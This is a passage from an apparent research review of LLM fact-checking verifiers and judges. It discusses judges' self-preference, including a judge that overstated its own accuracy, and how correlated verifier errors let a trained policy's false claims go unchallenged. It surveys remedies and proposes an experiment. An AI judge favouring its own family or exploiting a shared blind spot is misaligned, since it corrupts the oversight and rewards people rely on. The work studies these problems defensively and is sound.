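In both brackets, "own" means the judge's model. If a judge scores its own model 20 points above the others, and the other judges score that model only 5 points above, the excess is 15 points. The strictest judge on the panel was markedly less strict with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same company, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

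In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges likewise favoured customer-service agents from their own model family. Hiding the models' names may not help much, since it removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. The judges in that study seem to have favoured the content of the answers, perhaps because whatever leads a model to write an answer also leads it to find similar answers convincing. Self-preference could then come partly from shared beliefs.

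These three studies measure bias by comparing judges with one another, so they can't rule out that the judge's higher score was correct. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing judges' scores with a program's. It found that GPT-5.4 showed no overall self-preference when assessing how well models used tools. But when GPT-5.4 assessed whether models had called their tools in the right order, it overstated its own accuracy by 17 percentage points and no other model's by more than one.

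## Remedies that change who searches, who reads and what each one sees

A verifier's false belief or the wording of the claim can bias the verdict by affecting the query, the choice of pages or how those pages are read. Each remedy below prevents only some of these effects.

| Remedy | Dependence it cuts | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the claim until an answer exists | Query and reading on the claim's wording | Query and reading on the verifier's memory |
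| Search for and against the claim | Search results on one-sided wording | Reading on prior belief |
| Assign advocate and challenger roles | Verdict on a single line of argument | Every role on the same model and pages |
| Change the model that reads | Reading on the searcher's beliefs | Reading on the pages the searcher found |
| Require quotations and allow abstention | Verdict on invented evidence | Meaning of a quotation on the reader |
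| Look the fact up in a database | Verdict on search wording and page reading | Verdict on the choice and accuracy of the record |

### Hiding the claim

A model can't echo a claim it hasn't seen. In claim-hidden verification, one model turns the claim into an open question and sets the claimed answer aside. Another model, or the same one in a fresh conversation, searches and answers the question. Only then does a final step compare the two answers. For the Einstein claim, this would work as follows:

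1. The question writer reads that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theory of relativity. It asks, "For what work did Einstein receive the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics?" and stores "the theory of relativity".
2. The searcher sees only the question and searches for "Nobel Prize in Physics 1921 prize motivation".
3. The reader opens the Nobel Foundation's page and answers that the prize was for services to theoretical physics, especially the law of the photoelectric effect.
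4. The comparison step sets this answer beside the stored one, sees that they name different work, and returns "refuted".

The reader in step 3 isn't shown the claimed answer, so it can't read the source charitably to match it. But a searcher that has learned the misconception may still add "relativity" to the query, and the comparison step may still treat "theoretical physics" as covering relativity. The question can also leak the claim, as "Which part of relativity won Einstein the prize?" would. Even the neutral question assumes that Einstein won the 1921 prize, so that detail needs its own question.

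The procedure goes back to Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, who had a model check its own draft. The model writes an answer, plans questions that test its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In the "joint" version, the model can see the draft while it answers the questions. In the "factored" version, each question goes into a separate prompt without the draft. A further version adds an explicit check of each new answer against the draft. These are the results for Llama 65B:

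| Test | Draft only | Joint | Factored | Factored with explicit check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists (precision) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Wikipedia category lists (precision) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Biographies (factuality score) | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tests, but on biographies the explicit check added 7.7 points and hiding the draft added 2.9. With the draft hidden, precision on category lists (the share of listed names that are correct) was 0.22 for open questions and 0.19 for yes-or-no questions that contained the claim being checked. Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims put to it as yes-or-no questions, whether or not they were right.

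The method also removed correct material. The version that did best on Wikidata hid the draft but answered all the questions in one prompt. It cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also cut correct names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The loss was smaller for biographies, where the reported averages imply that correct facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

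Chain-of-Verification used no search, so it can correct an error only if the model answers correctly when asked about it separately. Many errors were of this kind. Only about 17% of the names in the model's Wikidata lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The method can't correct an error that the model repeats when questioned, such as the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise warns that the method may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data.

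Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FaVe*, applied a similar separation to search. Many systems search in rounds and use each answer to write the next query, so an early mistake can misdirect everything after it. FaVe writes all its queries before it has any answers, then answers each one separately from its own documents. The researchers tested it with the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna on 1,000 questions that need long answers:

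| Method | Reference claims covered | Statements backed by their citations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in rounds | 11.3% | 45.8% | 21.9 s |
| Write all queries first | 12.8% | 52.1% | 8.1 s |
| Full FaVe | 15.3% | 55.8% | 9.1 s |

The full version of FaVe also trains the query writer and picks the best of eight sets of queries, partly by how well the top search results match the queries. In a verifier, choosing queries this way could bring back echoing, because retrievers give high scores to pages that repeat the query.

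When the researchers let earlier answers influence later queries again, coverage fell to about the level of a single search. But a system that writes its queries in advance can't follow up on what it finds. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, searching in rounds was more accurate than writing all the queries first if the initial step found the right fact, which it did less than 18% of the time. FaVe answers questions from scratch instead of checking a claim, so its results show how early answers contaminate later searches, but not whether hiding a claim reduces false acceptance.

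*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small Llama model with a reward based on rechecking its answers while they are hidden from it. The model answers a question from a set of documents and splits its answer into smaller questions and answers. It then answers the smaller questions again from the same documents, without seeing its earlier answers. The original response gets a reward of 0 if every pair of answers matches and −1 otherwise. Training raised the model's average score on four tests of faithfulness to documents from 55% to about 75%.

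The main comparisons don't include a checker that could see the original response, so they can't show how much of the gain came from hiding it. The same model fills both roles, and training rewards both when their answers agree. If the model misreads a document the same way in both roles, the reward reinforces the mistake. The documents are fixed, so the method doesn't address biased searches.

Hiding the claim can also cause false rejections, because finding an answer is often harder than checking one. If a reader who can't see the claim finds the right answer 85% of the time, and every mismatch counts as a refutation, the verifier will reject about 15% of true claims. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, argues that a verifier needs a separate context from the model it checks, but that asking it to solve the whole problem again can introduce a second chain of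 errors. Apodex therefore gives its verifiers narrower questions. A verifier that hides the claim at first could respond to a mismatch by looking again with both answers in view.

### Searching for and against the claim

A verifier that does see the claim can write queries in pairs, one for evidence that the claim is true and one for evidence that it is false. It then takes the same number of results from each and reads them together. This doubles the number of searches.

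Two opposing queries have to differ in more than a negation. "Einstein Nobel Prize for relativity" and "Einstein Nobel Prize not for relativity" share almost all their words, so a keyword search engine would return much the same pages for both. A better opposing query describes what should exist if the claim is false, such as an official prize citation for other work.

There is little direct experimental evidence on paired queries. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* reports a 12.3% improvement over earlier methods for a system that searches from several angles, but the system also filters sources and reads full pages, so the improvement may not come from the queries. In the closest test, Bakke and Heggelund slanted searches each way and ran them separately. For the claim about Matt Gaetz and hospice fraud, the supporting, balanced and normal versions reached three different verdicts even though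 they had the same top three pieces of evidence. The difference must have come from lower-ranked evidence or later steps, so a verifier that merged only the top few results might gain little.

Some developers require the opposing search, as in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*. This can increase false rejections because, for many true claims, a determined search will find something that seems to contradict them. Pages may be out of date, use another name or describe a similar event. For example, a search for evidence against the true claim that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize will find pages that date his award to 1922.

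Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and a compulsory search finds an apparent contradiction for 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. If the verifier rejects every claim with an apparent contradiction, it rejects 70 false claims and 90 true ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. When most claims are true, even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong rejections.

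Requiring a verifier to search for opposing evidence does the most harm when its default rule treats any conflict as failure. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* has only two verdicts and marks a claim "not supported" if the evidence is contradictory or insufficient. A verifier could reduce the harm by holding counter-evidence to the same standard as support. A developer could also run the opposing search on claims known to be true and measure how often it wrongly leads to a "not supported" verdict. Telling models to seek disconfirming evidence had mixed effects in Xiao and Yu's experiment, greatly helping some models but making MiniMax less accurate.

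### Advocates and challengers

Another way to force opposition is to assign models to argue each side. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared this with using a larger model and with asking the same model five times, on 300 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. Instead of searching, every method read the same passages for a given claim, a mix of the annotators' evidence and passages written for other claims.

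In the Tribunal procedure, an Advocate and a Challenger each propose findings with exact quotations. A program checks that the quotations exist. An Auditor then reads the claim and the quotations without knowing who proposed them or which side they were meant to support. The program accepts a finding only if the Auditor reads it the same way as its proposer, and derives the verdict from the accepted findings. If it accepts none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

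The table compares some of the procedures. A "wrong decision" is a verdict of supported, refuted or conflicting that doesn't match the annotators' label. Its counts are calculated from the reported results.

| Procedure | Correct out of 300 | Wrong decisions | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
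| Gemma 31B judge | 157 | 38 | 3,909 | 59 |
| Five votes by the 9B judge | 196 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge, overruled when the Tribunal decides | 195 | not reported | about 21,000 | 157 |

Roles therefore helped about as much as five votes, at a similar cost. Both gains were small, and just reordering the passages and taking a vote changed whether 8% of the verdicts were correct. On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge got right.

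Counting correct verdicts favours procedures that decide often, since seven in ten of the claims were labelled supported or refuted. The 27B judge scores poorly on this measure but made far fewer wrong decisions than the 9B judge. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding false claims might prefer the 27B judge, although wrong decisions include false rejections as well as false acceptances.

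When Pavlíček and colleagues let the Tribunal overrule the judge, it also reversed between 3.8% and 5.1% of the judge's correct verdicts, depending on which models filled the roles. This exceeded the 2% limit they had set in advance.

An earlier comparison by the same researchers bears more directly on independence. One 9B model filled every role, and the Tribunal could search archived web pages. On 100 new claims, the Tribunal reached a decision on 50. It was right on all 25 that the judge had got right, and wrong on 22 of the 25 that the judge had got wrong. The phi coefficient between their errors is about 0.89, so the opposing roles and extra searches added almost no independence. The sample is small, and the judge and the Tribunal started from the same eight passages.

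Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, tried to make the roles more different. An Advocate looks for support and a Skeptic for objections, and neither sees the other's work. If their claims are too similar, the system runs both roles again with instructions to avoid each other's points. Eze tested this on 40 research hypotheses with DeepSeek-R1-32B in every role. The system marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for a debate between roles with matching instructions. But a single model criticising the hypotheses marked 20.1%, so the roles added little. The test had no correct answers to compare with, and some of the extra disputes may have been objections to true claims.

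### Giving the reading to another model

A developer can have one model search and a model from another family read the results. The reader has different weights, so it may not be biased toward the same false claim. This requires little beyond running a second model, but the benefit depends on where the counter-evidence was lost.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) sorted one fact-checking system's errors by whether the system had the evidence it needed. When evidence was easy to find, the system made 62 errors on claims that had reference evidence. It had all of that evidence to read in 56 of them, so better reading could in principle have corrected most of these errors. With full document stores, the evidence was missing from the store in 37 errors, present but not retrieved in 28, and completely retrieved in only 20. Replacing the reader could correct at most about a quarter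 of those errors. The true share may be lower, because for some claims "completely retrieved" meant only that the system had found the pages the annotators cited, which might not settle the claim.

Suppose a searcher shares the policy's false belief and finds and opens counter-evidence only half the time. If the reader takes into account 60% of the counter-evidence it sees and accepts claims unless it finds a contradiction, the verifier accepts 70% of shared errors. A reader from another model family that takes 95% into account would lower this to about 53%. No reader could lower it below 50%, because half the time the searcher doesn't retrieve the counter-evidence.

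The new reader may also have the same misconception, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Models that learned the relativity story from similar text may read too much into the Nobel citation in the same way.

Pavlíček and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and changed the model family of one role. They replaced the Qwen 27B Auditor with Gemma 31B and kept Qwen 27B as the Advocate and Challenger. On claims that the Qwen judge got wrong and the Tribunal decided, the Tribunal was wrong in 32 of 59 cases with the Gemma Auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen one. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that Gemma made the errors more independent.

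The researchers also compared the errors of pairs of single judges, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, much as CAPA does. Qwen 27B and Gemma scored 0.78, while the two Qwen judges scored only 0.52. When Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. Both often answered "not enough information" when the annotators had accepted the evidence, so a shared standard of proof may explain much of this agreement.

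The choice of Auditor mattered much more than the choice of proposers. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, regardless of the proposers. The most useful pairing used Qwen 27B to propose and Qwen 9B to audit. It improved the 27B judge by 10 points, to 186 correct verdicts. The 9B judge alone also reached 186, in less than a fifth of the time that the 27B judge and Tribunal took together.

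These models were small, ran in a compressed form and had their reasoning mode turned off. The judges' prompt came from earlier work with the 9B model and may have favoured that model. Developers can still use the study's approach to test candidate readers on the same claims and choose one whose errors differ, because a model's family is a poor guide to whether they will.

### Quotations and permission to abstain

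A verifier that must quote its evidence exactly can't easily invent a source, since a program can check whether the words appear on the page. *DecomposeRL* (2026) instructs the model to answer each question from the evidence document, quote the relevant passage, and say "I don't know" if it finds none.

A program can confirm that a quotation exists but not that it supports the claim. "For his services to Theoretical Physics" is a real quotation that a charitable reader could use to support the Einstein claim. Eze required a 120-character quotation for every supported claim and had a separate model rate how strongly each quotation implied its claim. The average score was 0.338, almost the same as the 0.340 for a single critic. The rate of hallucinated claims was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for the critic, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

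Pavlíček and colleagues tested both rules by withholding the annotators' evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims, so the ideal response was usually to abstain. The 9B judge still decided 43 of 300 claims. The 9B Tribunal, which needs a verified quotation for every decision, decided 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal ruled it refuted, quoting a passage about "React 365", a prank website in an unrelated story. The quotation was genuine, and the Auditor agreed that it refuted the claim.

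In this test, 63% to 81% of decisions matched the correct label. Some passages may have been relevant by accident, or the models may have answered from memory. If so, a quotation can make a verdict look based on evidence when it came from the model's prior belief.

Using the 27B model as Auditor cut the Tribunal's decisions on withheld evidence from 38 to 25, but the same caution led to unnecessary abstentions. For example, one claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information".

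A "conflicting" option helps only if the procedure uses it. Of the 45 claims in the sample with conflicting evidence, the 9B judge identified seven and the Tribunals identified none. A Tribunal can return "conflicting" only when its Auditor accepts findings on both sides, which happened in two of 958 decisions. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes collecting supporting and refuting passages in separate sets, each large enough to include a genuine passage of its kind if the search returned one. A verifier would then have to look at both sides before deciding, but the method can't add counter-evidence that the search missed.

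A stricter standard of evidence does reduce false acceptance. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in scientific papers and can require more or less evidence before it labels a claim "supported":

| System | Claims given a verdict | False support |
|---|---|---|
| FactReview, standard | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| FactReview, lenient | 84.7% | 10.4% |
| Codex, a general-purpose agent | 81.7% | 15.3% |

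The lenient version reached a verdict on more claims than Codex and still gave false support less often, so abstention alone can't explain the improvement. Moving to the standard version cut false support by another 3.6 points and left 7.1% more of the claims without a verdict. In training, rewarding an abstention as little as a refutation would discourage true but obscure details, as the strict default rule does.

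### Looking the fact up

A verifier can check some facts without a web search. A model can turn "Einstein was born in Ulm" into a subject, a property and a value, and a program can look up the birthplace in a database and compare it. A biased query or a charitable reading of a page then can't affect the result. A table of laureates could also confirm the year and field of Einstein's prize, but a model would still have to interpret the sentence that gives the reason for it.

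Dhuliawala and colleagues used such lookups for grading. They asked for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, and took the correct names from Wikidata, typically about 600 per question. The comparison takes little compute and is consistent, but it counts a real politician who is missing from the database as a hallucination. A lookup can also return the record of another person with the same name. And if an error in the database came from a source that the models also learned from, the lookup will confirm it.

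Brown and colleagues propose that a judge has less room to justify a suggested verdict when a narrow check, such as a test suite, settles the matter. The judge has more room when it chooses what to check in a database and how to interpret the contents. This is their interpretation of differences between datasets, which also differed in other ways, but it fits their finding that expert notes often swayed judges on database tasks. It gives some reason to expect a benefit from having a program make the comparison as well as retrieve the record.

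Programs make their own mistakes, though. Pavlíček and colleagues had verifiers check the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single judges correctly refuted the claim, but every Tribunal abstained. In one Tribunal, both proposers and the Auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but the program blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a time period. Rules of this kind blocked 6% to 15% of all proposed findings after the Auditor had agreed with them.

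### An experiment that would measure independence

Most of these studies measure accuracy, which can improve even if the verifier's remaining errors stay just as correlated with the policy's. A direct test would compare the verifier's acceptance rate for shared errors (*a*₁) with its acceptance rate for the policy's other false claims (*a*₀).

The experiment would start with false claims that the policy repeatedly asserts when it answers closed-book. Two candidate verifiers, A and B, would judge these claims closed-book. Their verdicts would sort the claims into those accepted by only A, only B, both or neither. For every claim, each model would take a turn at searching and at reading. In another condition, researchers would skip the search and give each reader the same decisive evidence.

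Here are invented acceptance rates for false claims that only A believes, under a rule that accepts claims unless the reader finds a contradiction:

| Source of evidence | A reads | B reads |
|---|---|---|
| A searches | 58% | 46% |
| B searches | 37% | 19% |
| Fixed good evidence | 30% | 10% |

Changing only the reader lowers acceptance from 58% to 46%, while changing only the searcher lowers it to 37%. Search is therefore the larger source of error in this example. But A still accepts 30% of the claims when it has decisive evidence, so better queries alone would not be enough.

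A might be worse than B at searching and reading. If so, A should also do worse on the claims that only B believes. If belief explains the results instead, A should do better than B on those claims. The claims that both believe would show how much a second model helps when it holds the same misconception.

The researchers would calculate *a*₁ and *a*₀ for each verifier working alone, and report the difference and the ratio. They should use a saved copy of the web so that both models search the same pages, and log which counter-evidence each search returned and which of it each reader opened. Testing true claims as well would show whether a remedy only makes the verifier reject more claims, true or false. Repeating each check would separate random errors from those a policy could exploit every time.

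The main obstacle is finding enough firmly held false beliefs. The experiment would need roughly 350 shared errors and 350 other false claims to reliably distinguish an acceptance rate of 40% from one of 30%. But strong models often abandon their guesses when questioned, as GPT-5 did with most of its closed-book answers to BrowseComp.

Several studies have carried out parts of this design. Sun and colleagues sorted claims by the models' closed-book verdicts, then supplied evidence and found that confident errors were harder to correct. But the claims came from fact-checking datasets instead of a policy, and the models did not search. The results also can't supply *a*₀, because models that had correctly rejected a false claim then saw fabricated evidence for it, not genuine evidence against it. The closed-book prompt allowed only "support" or "refute", so some apparent beliefs may have been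 consistent guesses. Asking the open question as well would help identify those guesses.

Of these studies, the one by Pavlíček and colleagues comes closest to exchanging searcher and reader. It swapped the models that selected quotations and the one that read them. With Qwen 27B selecting and Qwen 9B reading, the Tribunal's errors scored 0.34 for similarity with the 27B judge's and 0.62 with the 9B judge's, so they were more like those of the model that read. However, all the models received the same passages, and the study didn't record what they believed before reading. Xiao and Yu logged each stage of a free search, but they used a planted hint about fictional people in place of a real belief.

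For judges used as training rewards, the nearest example is the hidden-answer checker of Li and colleagues. They measured how faithful the trained model became to its documents, but neither *a*₁ nor *a*₀ for the checker can be inferred from that. A more direct test would train two copies of the same policy, one with a verifier that believes a chosen set of the policy's falsehoods and one with an equally accurate verifier that doesn't. If search made the verifiers' verdicts independent of their beliefs, those falsehoods would disappear equally fast from both policies.
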